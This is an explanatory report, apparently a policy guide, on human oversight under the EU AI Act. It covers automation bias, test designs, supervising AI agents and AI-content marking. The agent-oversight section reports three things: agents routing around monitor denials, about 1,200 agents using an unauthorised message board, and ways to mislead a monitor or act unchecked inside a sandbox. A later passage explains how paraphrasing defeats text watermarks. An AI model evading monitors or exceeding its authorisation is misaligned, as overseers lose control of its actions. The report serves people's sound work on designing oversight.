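A single wrong refusal rarely proves automation bias, and re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment after a complaint would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions. An expert who saw from the logs that a caseworker approved each refusal within 63 seconds and never opened a payslip could conclude that the arrangement encouraged bias, even though nobody could show that it caused a particular refusal.

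People may disagree about the correct answer. In the earlier hiring example, the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so it fails its provider's 80% threshold. But if an employer picked seven of the 20 candidates at random, women would get three places or fewer half the time. Inviting one more woman would also have made the selection rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the tool's selection may therefore be right that the gap means little.

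The provider's threshold does not bind her either. She has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on fixed statistical limits. With 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance would no longer plausibly explain the gap, but people could still disagree about whether differences in qualifications justified it.

### The risk of overcorrection

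A provider that fears a penalty for automation bias has a reason to make overseers doubt everything, for instance by attaching a warning to every score. If caseworkers then reject sound recommendations, the city and its applicants suffer, not the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human mistakes. Lawmakers could defend that choice if they made it openly, but some families would still be wrongly refused aid because a caseworker rejected the software's recommendation to grant it.

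### Warnings and training

Warnings are supposed to make people check more often. The closest precedent Laux and Ruschemeier found is work on racial and gender bias in American courts, where proposals include on-screen reminders, slower decision-making and a record of past decisions that could reveal a pattern. But automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, so slowing decisions down may help more than a reminder.

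Warnings and training aren't enough to prevent automation bias. The students in the flight simulator, the clinicians reading knee scans and the physicians in Pakistan had all received one or the other, and many still followed wrong advice. But none of those experiments included a comparison group without the warning or training, so they don't show how much it helped.

General warnings can also lead users to overcorrect, because users can't tell from them which outputs to doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. The caseworker, for example, would learn that scores are unreliable for self-employed people with old tax records and fairly reliable for employees with current ones. Such training costs little, but the provider must have measured those error rates, and someone must update the material whenever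 the model changes.

### Judging before seeing the score

A caseworker who sees a risk score before opening the file may read the file as an explanation of the score. If she has to record her own view first, she needs to look at the evidence, and any disagreement with the score becomes obvious. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. A screen could also delay the score for a minute, or show it only on request.

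*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, says the best-studied structural remedy for automation bias is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. It cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, although participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not force them to think. A provider that chooses its interface based on customer preference could therefore end up with the one that encourages the most bias.

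The remedy also takes time. At 20 minutes per application, judging all 400 before seeing the score would take as many caseworkers as working without the software. Judging a random sample is more realistic, since 20 files a day would take one caseworker six hours and 40 minutes.

Even a sample would let the office compare first judgments with final decisions, which it otherwise cannot do. It could then detect automation bias when a caseworker repeatedly abandons sound judgments after seeing wrong scores, a pattern that no single decision could show. Recording a view first might also make people reluctant to give up a wrong initial judgment, and the office could detect that from the same records.

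Regular practice without the score would also help caseworkers keep their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a system weakens the skills needed to oversee it, particularly for rare and difficult cases. A caseworker who has spent three years confirming scores may no longer be able to assess an unusual household from the documents alone.

### Explanations that people can check

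An explanation may help an overseer notice a mistake, but it can also make a wrong output more persuasive, as it did for the clinicians choosing antidepressants. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on human users showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

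Suppose the screen gives "no payslip for March" as the reason for a low score. If the payslip is in the file, the caseworker can find it and reject the score within seconds. If the reason is "low household stability", she would have to reassess the family to check it, so she is more likely to accept it. Providers should therefore test whether an explanation leads people to the evidence, as well as whether they understand it.

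In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer. But the study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, and that measure alone can't show whether they became better at telling good advice from bad.

Checking also has to lead to corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. A provider can't do much about attitudes, but it can make rejecting a score as quick as accepting one, which is probably the cheapest of all the remedies.

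### Showing uncertainty

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving people a range instead of a single figure. If the welfare office treats 50 as the dividing line, a score of 43 looks like a refusal, but a caseworker who sees a range of 30 to 56 can tell that the system can't settle the case.

The display helps only if the uncertainty it shows is accurate. A system with little data on self-employed people may still give their scores a narrow range, and a caseworker would then trust a wrong score more than if she had seen only the number. The clinicians reading knee scans saw the AI's confidence level, and its wrong diagnoses still sometimes misled them. No group in that experiment saw the diagnosis without the confidence level, so the display may have helped somewhat.

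Wide ranges for everyone would be accurate but useless if caseworkers learned to ignore them. A provider could also easily use them to encourage overcorrection while appearing cautious. One check is to count how often the correct result falls inside the range for each group of applicants.

### Accountability and a second reader

Accountability should reduce automation bias by giving people a reason to check more carefully. The experiments on pilots had mixed results, and the more promising ones held people responsible for accuracy or overall performance. The welfare office could do this by rereading a random sample of each caseworker's files and discussing mistakes in both directions.

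*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking people for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with a system. Many offices require a reason only for an override, which makes agreement easier. But at 400 recommendations a day, writing a one-minute note on each would take six hours and 40 minutes, and staff would soon start reusing a stock phrase. The office could instead require reasons only for refusals, and require each note to mention a document in the file.

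A second overseer can catch errors the first one misses, if the two judge independently. Suppose each flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, like the careful overseer in the earlier example, and either can send a file back. Together they would flag 42 of 50 wrong outputs, compared with 30 for one overseer. They would also flag about 180 of the 950 right outputs instead of 95, and the office would pay for twice as much reading.

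Real pairs will probably do worse, because both people see the same persuasive recommendation and tend to miss the same hard-to-spot errors. The two-person crews in the flight simulator showed no less bias than people working alone. The second reader would be more useful if she never saw the score, although each file would then take her 20 minutes instead of six.

### Planted errors

AESIA also recommends testing whether people notice errors with a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. An aid system, for example, might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right amount. The provider supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and in training.

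AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, because in live work they could become real ones. Airport security, by contrast, tests screeners during live work. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that the threat was fictional, whether or not they noticed it, and managers can track how many each screener finds.

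| | Forced error mode | Threat image projection |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | During tests and training | During ordinary work |
| What it measures | Whether people can find errors when they may expect a test | Whether they find them on a normal shift |
| Main risk | People check more carefully than usual | A planted error affects a real person |

The airport method measures everyday attention better, and it shows screeners threats more often, which should help keep them looking. A welfare office could copy it by adding fictional families to the queue, without altering anyone's score. The software would stop each fictional file before any letter or payment went out, then tell the caseworker whether she had found the error. Ten fictional files a day at six minutes each would take an hour.

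AESIA's objection is still a good reason not to change real applicants' scores, since a software fault could cause a wrongful refusal. Planted errors also test only the kinds of mistake someone anticipated, and staff may learn to recognise invented families. AESIA cites no trial showing that its mode reduces automation bias, so for now the main argument for it is its value as a measurement.

### What a better screen cannot fix

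Remedies for automation bias that work for an afternoon may fail once the job becomes tedious. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study in which eight university tutors oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the chatbot's behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

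After two months, the researchers added six features to the tutors' software. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could discuss examples with one another. Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and none reported less. But they rated the workload somewhat harder to tolerate, perhaps because the semester was ending or because they still doubted the work was worth the effort.

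The new features left two problems unsolved. During the study, the team used the tutors' comments only once to change the chatbot, so most of the tutors' work had no visible result. The tutors also had no common standard for what the chatbot should do, and they contradicted one another and sometimes themselves. Faas and colleagues conclude that software can show overseers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as an error.

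The study did not measure automation bias, and eight tutors are too few for statistical conclusions. A welfare office can still apply its findings by telling caseworkers what happened after their overrides and giving them a written rule on, say, irregular income. The filter would work less well there, because if caseworkers choose the files that interest them, nobody may read the dull ones, which could contain just as many mistakes.

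### Checklists, experiments and the draft standard

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two main ways an authority could check compliance with Article 14(4)(b). With a checklist, an auditor might ask whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to trust AI too much and has had adequate training. An experiment would measure how many errors real overseers detect and correctly override while supervising the system for a set period.

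An office could meet every item on the checklist even if its caseworkers missed every error. An experiment would reveal this, but it requires people trained in research methods, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. The paper suggests using the checklist and adding an experiment where it leaves doubt. It warns that without a concrete standard, organisations could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

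The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to draw on both approaches. The contents list published by DIN includes clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The second suggests that the drafters thought a warning was not enough. But the two clauses together take up less than a page, so they are unlikely to set out a detailed procedure or a pass mark.

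Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Providers would then have to replace a remedy if new evidence showed that it didn't work. Laux and Ruschemeier think testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest a checklist that psychologists have verified.

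A sensible compromise would be to require experiments for systems that many deployers use and whose wrong outputs can do serious harm. The provider could then spread the cost across its customers. A checklist might be enough for a system whose errors are easy to reverse.

### A test for the aid office

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is a useful model. In its experiment, cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft in ten scenarios, before and after receiving advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested and trained, and whether the advice was right.

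The aid-scoring company could adapt this design with 24 caseworkers from several cities. Two specialists who have not seen the scores would first decide 60 old applications, with the names removed, and replace any on which they disagree. Each caseworker would then handle all 60 files, 20 in each of three ways:

- without a recommendation
- with the recommendation on the ordinary screen
- with the recommendation appearing only after she records her own judgment

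Asking caseworkers to record their own judgment first reduces automation bias, so a test that always did this would underestimate the bias in normal work. The ordinary screen therefore needs its own set of files. The company would rotate the files so that each appears in all three conditions, and would make five of the 20 recommendations wrong in each of the last two conditions. This 25% error rate is higher than the system's real rate of 8.5% and may make people more alert than usual, but at the real rate each caseworker would have only one or two errors to find.

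Suppose that caseworkers using the ordinary screen accept 45% of wrong recommendations and reject 6% of right ones, and that these rates are 30% and 8% when they judge first. The table applies those rates to 10,000 real applications, of which the system gets 850 wrong.

| | Ordinary screen | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 383 of 850 | 255 of 850 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 549 of 9,150 | 732 of 9,150 |
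| Wrong decisions in total | 932 | 987 |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation reduces automation bias by a third but leads to 55 more wrong decisions overall. Reviewers accept 128 fewer wrong recommendations but reject 183 more correct ones, so judging first is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That might be true if most of the wrong recommendations they accepted were to refuse aid to eligible people, and most of the correct ones they rejected were to refuse aid to ineligible people. The company should therefore report refusals and grants separately.

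Chance differences are also more likely with fewer caseworkers. With 24, each condition yields 120 decisions on wrong recommendations. If those decisions were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of 15 percentage points or more about one time in 60. With eight caseworkers, it would do so about one time in six, so a single office could easily adopt a useless remedy or discard a good one.

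The experiment would take each caseworker a little over two working days, or more than 50 working days in total. The company should run it before release and again after a substantial change to the model or the screen. The experiment can't reproduce each city's workload, so a city that gives its overseers 63 seconds per file should repeat at least the ordinary-screen part at that speed, ideally by putting fictional files in the normal queue.

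The timing of a test can also affect its result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool, then drifted back towards their old habits. A test in the first month might therefore measure behaviour that has disappeared by the end of the year.

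## How can people oversee systems that act faster than they can check?

The caseworkers in the proposed test judge one finished recommendation at a time. An AI agent instead uses a language model to plan a task and then carries out the steps itself, such as opening records, running commands and sending emails. Suppose the welfare office replaces its scoring software with an agent that takes 40 steps on each of 400 applications a day. One overseer working seven hours would have less than 1.6 seconds to approve each of the 16,000 steps.

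### Why approving every step fails

Companies already run too many agents for anyone to follow individually. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during a security test in July 2026. One person spending a minute on each agent's log would have needed 20 hours.

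Speed causes a separate problem when actions take effect immediately. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds. Readers can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a target, since 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each.

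The role of AI in the errors is disputed. According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI led to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The AI Act would not cover such a system even in Europe, because it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

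Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. The welfare office's agent might read a doctor's letter in an applicant's file, summarise the applicant's circumstances in its notes, and email those notes to the landlord to confirm the rent. A caseworker could reasonably approve each step, and the landlord would still learn about the applicant's illness.

An approval request may not show what a step does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in the study. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request contained too little information for them to judge it.

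### What happens when agents keep asking

Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software developers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning people stop paying attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes the same habit among users of Cursor, another coding tool.

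A high approval rate, like a low override rate, proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue can explain the fall, but not why five out of six testers approved the command early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

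Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Only 20% logged or audited agents' actions, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

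Knowing about the danger did not make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were more careful about approving several of the riskiest actions, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

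Reviewers' habits also change over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% from people's earliest reviews to their latest. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

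Some experienced users supervise by interrupting the system instead of approving each action. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's finding that users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions when they are new to it and in over 40% once they are experienced. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Interviews suggest that developers don't watch agents very closely, even though watching for trouble seems a sensible alternative to checking every step. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They put more effort into planning the work beforehand and reviewing the result, and to save time they often relied on quick glances or passing tests,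 which catch only the mistakes that the test writers thought of.

### What could replace approval of every step

The table shows six alternatives. Alerts and later review are also among the draft European standard's three categories of oversight measure.

| Method | In the welfare office | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limits fixed in advance | The agent can't email anyone except the applicant | Useful actions that nobody foresaw |
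| Approval of irreversible actions only | A caseworker approves each refusal | Control over small steps that add up |
| Alerts | A supervisor hears when refusals double | Problems for which nobody set an alert |
| Delayed execution | Letters and payments wait until the next day | Speed, including for families with no money |
| Sampling afterwards | A supervisor rereads random cases each month | The chance to prevent the errors she finds |
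| Automated monitor | A second AI system blocks or reports suspicious steps | A human look at whatever the monitor lets through |

### Limits that people set beforehand

Coding agents often run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and need permission to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone for approval.

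Limits on what an agent can do work even when the overseer is tired, but someone has to predict what the agent will need to do. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring. People also loosen limits that get in their way. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users had let their agents run every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program.

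Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background can set good limits for an AI agent. The 113 American participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for, such as posting publicly that they were travelling. One group approved or refused each action. A second decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. A third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

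The people who set rules blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Their "never" rules stopped every action they covered. Yan did not assign all the rule-setters at random, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that the welfare office should set firm prohibitions itself rather than leave each caseworker to choose between "ask" and "never".

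An AI agent should not use past approvals to decide what it may do without asking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a caseworker approves 50 emails without reading them, the agent should not treat that as permission to send the 51st without asking.

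### Fewer approvals, and time to cancel

If an agent asks for approval only before irreversible actions, the overseer has more time to check each one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. But it is hard to decide what counts as irreversible. The office can correct one underpayment of €10, but if the agent underpays 5,000 families for a year, some will have moved away or fallen into debt. If the rule covers only single actions, the office will miss this harm, so it also needs limits on totals.

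People can also approve a plan before the agent starts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, so they seem to read plans more critically. A plan can also reveal a harmful combination of actions, such as reading medical letters and then writing to landlords. However, the agent may depart from the plan, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers were less likely to notice this because they tended to treat an approved plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

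Delaying an action's effects is useful even if nobody reviews every case. Suppose an update makes the agent refuse all self-employed applicants. The first refusal looks plausible, but by evening there are 40, and an alert shows the pattern. If the letters don't go out until the next morning, a supervisor can cancel all 40 before then. Without the alert, the delay would only make families wait longer. Delay also can't help a system that has to react within seconds, such as an insulin pump responding to a fall in blood sugar.

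### How much a random sample can reveal

Sampling afterwards tells an office whether it has a problem. If a share p of actions is wrong and the checker notices a share d of the errors in front of her, the probability of finding at least one error in n random checks is:

1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ

If 1% of a system's actions are wrong, a person who checks 300 of them and never misses an error has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she notices only 60% of errors, her chance falls to 84%, and she would need to check about 500 actions to get back to 95%.

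| Share of actions wrong | Chance of finding an error in 300 checks, if the checker misses none | If she notices 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 16% |

A sample of this size can easily miss rare errors, which matters if each one is serious. A clean sample is also weaker evidence if the checker overlooks some errors. If a perfect checker finds nothing wrong in 300 actions, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the checker notices only 60% of errors, the office can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 1.7%.

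Checking a sample also leaves most errors unfixed. At 16,000 steps a day, a 1% error rate means 160 wrong steps. A perfect checker who examined 300 of the day's steps would find about three errors and leave the other 157 in place. The sample is valuable if those three lead someone to the cause. The office should also sample whole applications instead of single steps, because the email to the landlord looks harmless unless the checker knows what the agent had read.

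### Automated monitors that report to people

An automated monitor can check every action at the agent's speed. In Anthropic's experiment, such a monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. OpenAI's monitor reviewed the 720 actions outside the sandbox and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of those cases, and three reached a person.

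Monitors do less well when the danger is subtler. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its monitor on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The monitor missed 17% of these cases. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic accepts that relying on the monitor is arguably worse for someone who would otherwise check every action carefully.

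In tests, Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's monitor into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the monitor does not check its actions.

Reporting a problem to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. The automated reviewer in Yan's experiment referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who still approved 46% of them. A monitor should therefore report what is wrong, such as medical details in an email, and not just ask for permission again.

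Even a good monitor needs checking, but the more errors it stops, the harder it is to find the rest by random sampling. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are wrong and the monitor stops 83 of them. Only about 0.17% of the actions it lets through are wrong, so 300 random checks have just a 40% chance of finding one, even if the checker recognizes every error. The office would learn more by also planting known kinds of error in a test environment and counting how many the monitor catches.

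### Would this count as effective oversight?

Article 14 does not apply to most coding agents, because writing software is not a listed high-risk use, but it would apply to an agent that decides who receives aid. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, notes that the Commission's drafts cover agentic systems. Dividing an agent's work into small steps would probably not take it outside the rules, as with a CV tool split into modules. The guidelines help decide whether an agent is high-risk, but not how closely people must supervise it.

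The case for accepting the alternatives starts with Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective and proportionate but does not generally require a person to approve each action. The philosopher Kevin Baum and Johann Laux go further. According to a summary by Faas and colleagues, they argue that someone who must approve every output is part of the process, and that routine approval provides no oversight at all. In their account, oversight means being able to correct the process from outside, which people can do by setting limits beforehand, intervening live or reviewing records later. On this view, an office with firm limits and regular audits oversees its agent better than one whose caseworker clicks "approve" 16,000 times a day.

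The text also supports a stricter reading. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system while it is in use, so an automated monitor can assist the overseer but not replace her. She must be able to override outputs and stop the system, which she cannot do by rereading a sample three weeks later. AESIA's advice that a person validate each action fits this reading.

The law doesn't have to treat an agent's speed as fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that even a very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before each action. If people can't oversee an agent at full speed, the provider could slow it down or give it a narrower task.

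The stricter reading is convincing for refusals of aid and other decisions that are hard to undo, but much less so for the thousands of minor steps before them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to intervene, not that they intervene every time. An agent could plausibly comply if a caseworker reviewed refusals before they took effect, the office could reverse the other steps, someone could stop the agent at any moment, and tests showed that the arrangement caught errors. Sampling or a monitor alone would probably not be enough. No court has decided the question.

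A refusal that no person considered beforehand would probably still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, whatever an authority accepted under the AI Act.

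## What must people be told when they meet an AI system or its output?

When the welfare office's AI agent emails a landlord to confirm a tenant's rent, the landlord may assume that a caseworker wrote it. Article 50 of the AI Act is meant to prevent such misunderstandings through four duties, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
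| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | The fact is obvious |
| Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing and minor changes |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features | Deployer | None for ordinary uses |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Text under editorial control; lighter rules for creative works |

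Each duty also has an exception for systems that the law permits for fighting crime, such as an AI agent used in an undercover investigation. People who report a crime through a police chatbot must still be told that it is an AI.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

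### Saying that a system is AI

The company that makes the welfare office's chatbot must design it to tell people that it is AI, at the latest when the conversation starts. If the city developed the chatbot itself, the duty falls on the city. The Commission lists several kinds of notice that are not enough on their own:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions, which people rarely read
- an invisible watermark, which people can't see
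- a vague name such as "assistant", or a human-like profile that may mislead users
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI", which doesn't identify the chatbot
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs", which many people won't understand

A first message reading "You are chatting with an AI system" would usually be enough. However, the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, including health, legal or financial advice, complaints, AI companions, and conversations with children or other vulnerable people. The welfare chatbot serves many people who are elderly, ill or in distress, so it probably needs to give reminders. It must also identify itself as an AI system whenever someone asks or seems confused about what it is.

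A provider can skip the notice if it is obvious that the system is AI. The provider has to work out who is likely to use the system, including unintended users, and whether an average, reasonably attentive member of that audience would realise it is AI. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a chatbot open to the public generally does not, even though most people know that chatbots exist.

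People also receive AI-written messages without interacting with AI directly. If a caseworker asks a language model to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, this duty does not require the office to tell the applicant that AI drafted it. The exemption applies only if the caseworker actually reviews the draft, and having the option to step in is not enough.

### For whom is an agent acting?

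An agent that books appointments or negotiates contracts may deal with people who never chose to use it. Under the guidelines, it must tell them that it is AI and whom it is acting for, so they know who gave it authority and who is accountable for what it does. The welfare office's agent might begin an email, "I am an AI system writing for the city's welfare office."

Article 50 itself requires only that people be told they are interacting with AI. The duty to name the person or organisation behind an agent comes from the Commission's interpretation, which a provider could challenge in court.

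Naming that organisation can also reveal private information, since the landlord in this example would learn that the tenant has probably applied for aid. The guidelines do not discuss this problem, but data protection law still applies, so the office might do better to ask the tenant for a copy of the lease.

Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, and must then design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. The agent must also identify itself to the person instructing it when it reaches key steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting a result that depends on another AI system's output.

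A fraudster's agent could claim to represent the welfare office. The Commission therefore suggests credentials that the recipient can verify, such as those in the EU's planned digital identity wallets, but expects them only where feasible.

### Reading emotions and sorting people

If the welfare office used software to infer from callers' voices whether they were angry, it would have to tell the callers before the analysis began. The same duty would apply if it analysed recordings of the calls later. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from their faces needs a visible sign at every entrance to the room where it does so.

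These notices can be short because Article 50 does not require the deployer to explain why it uses the system. Data protection law does require that explanation, and a deployer can combine the two notices. Telling people about a system does not make it lawful. The AI Act prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in schools, so the office could not monitor its own caseworkers' moods even if it told them. Emotion recognition that the Act permits is high-risk.

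### How marking works

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. An app that generates a video can add a record stating that AI made it, then sign the record digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether someone has altered the signed content or record. But the signature can't help if the whole record is missing. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and converting or uploading a file may delete it.

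A watermark is a pattern of slight changes that the app makes to the content's pixels or sounds. People don't notice the pattern, but a detector can find it. It can survive a screenshot or moderate compression. Heavy cropping, a deliberate attack or passing the video through another AI model may destroy it.

A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. In one common method, a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into two equal groups at each step, and the model favours one group. The detector uses the same key to count the favoured tokens. These make up about 50% of ordinary text by chance, and the table uses an assumed 65% for watermarked text.

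| Watermarked text | Favoured tokens | Chance that ordinary text of that length scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | Less than 1 in 50,000 |
| 40 tokens, unedited | 26 | About 1 in 25 |
| 200 tokens, half of them replaced by paraphrasing | 115 | About 1 in 50 |

Short or paraphrased text is hard to identify. A detector that flagged every 200-token text with at least 115 favoured tokens would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 texts written by people. Translation can remove even more of the pattern of favoured tokens than paraphrasing does.

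### Why the Code asks for several layers

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, on how to meet the marking and labelling duties. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) states that, in most cases, no single marking technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough for Article 50. Companies that sign the provider section must normally use both signed metadata and a watermark for audio, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Metadata can carry precise information that any compatible software can read, while a watermark is harder to remove but usually needs its maker's own detector.

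Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither a watermark nor metadata. The Code also lets providers restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading.

Providers may add a third layer by keeping a fingerprint, a compact description of each output, and comparing suspicious files against it. A fingerprint can still match after someone has removed the file's marks, though the match may fail if the file has been heavily altered. Fingerprinting requires the provider to keep records of its system's outputs, which creates privacy risks. The Code does not accept fingerprints alone. It also does not rely on forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, because the drafters judged it too immature.

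The Code encourages providers to record more about a file's origin, such as which system made it and when. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, takes this to mean metadata based on C2PA and CAWG, two related sets of specifications for recording where content came from.

Marks help the public only if people can read them, so the Code requires a detector that is generally free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, except by journalists, researchers or authorities. Someone who doesn't know which system made a video might currently have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal to each file that points to the right detector.

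Even then, a negative result proves little, because someone may have removed the marks, or the video may come from a system whose provider never added any. The Act also covers open-source systems, but a person who runs one on their own computer may be able to switch the watermark off.

### What providers need not mark

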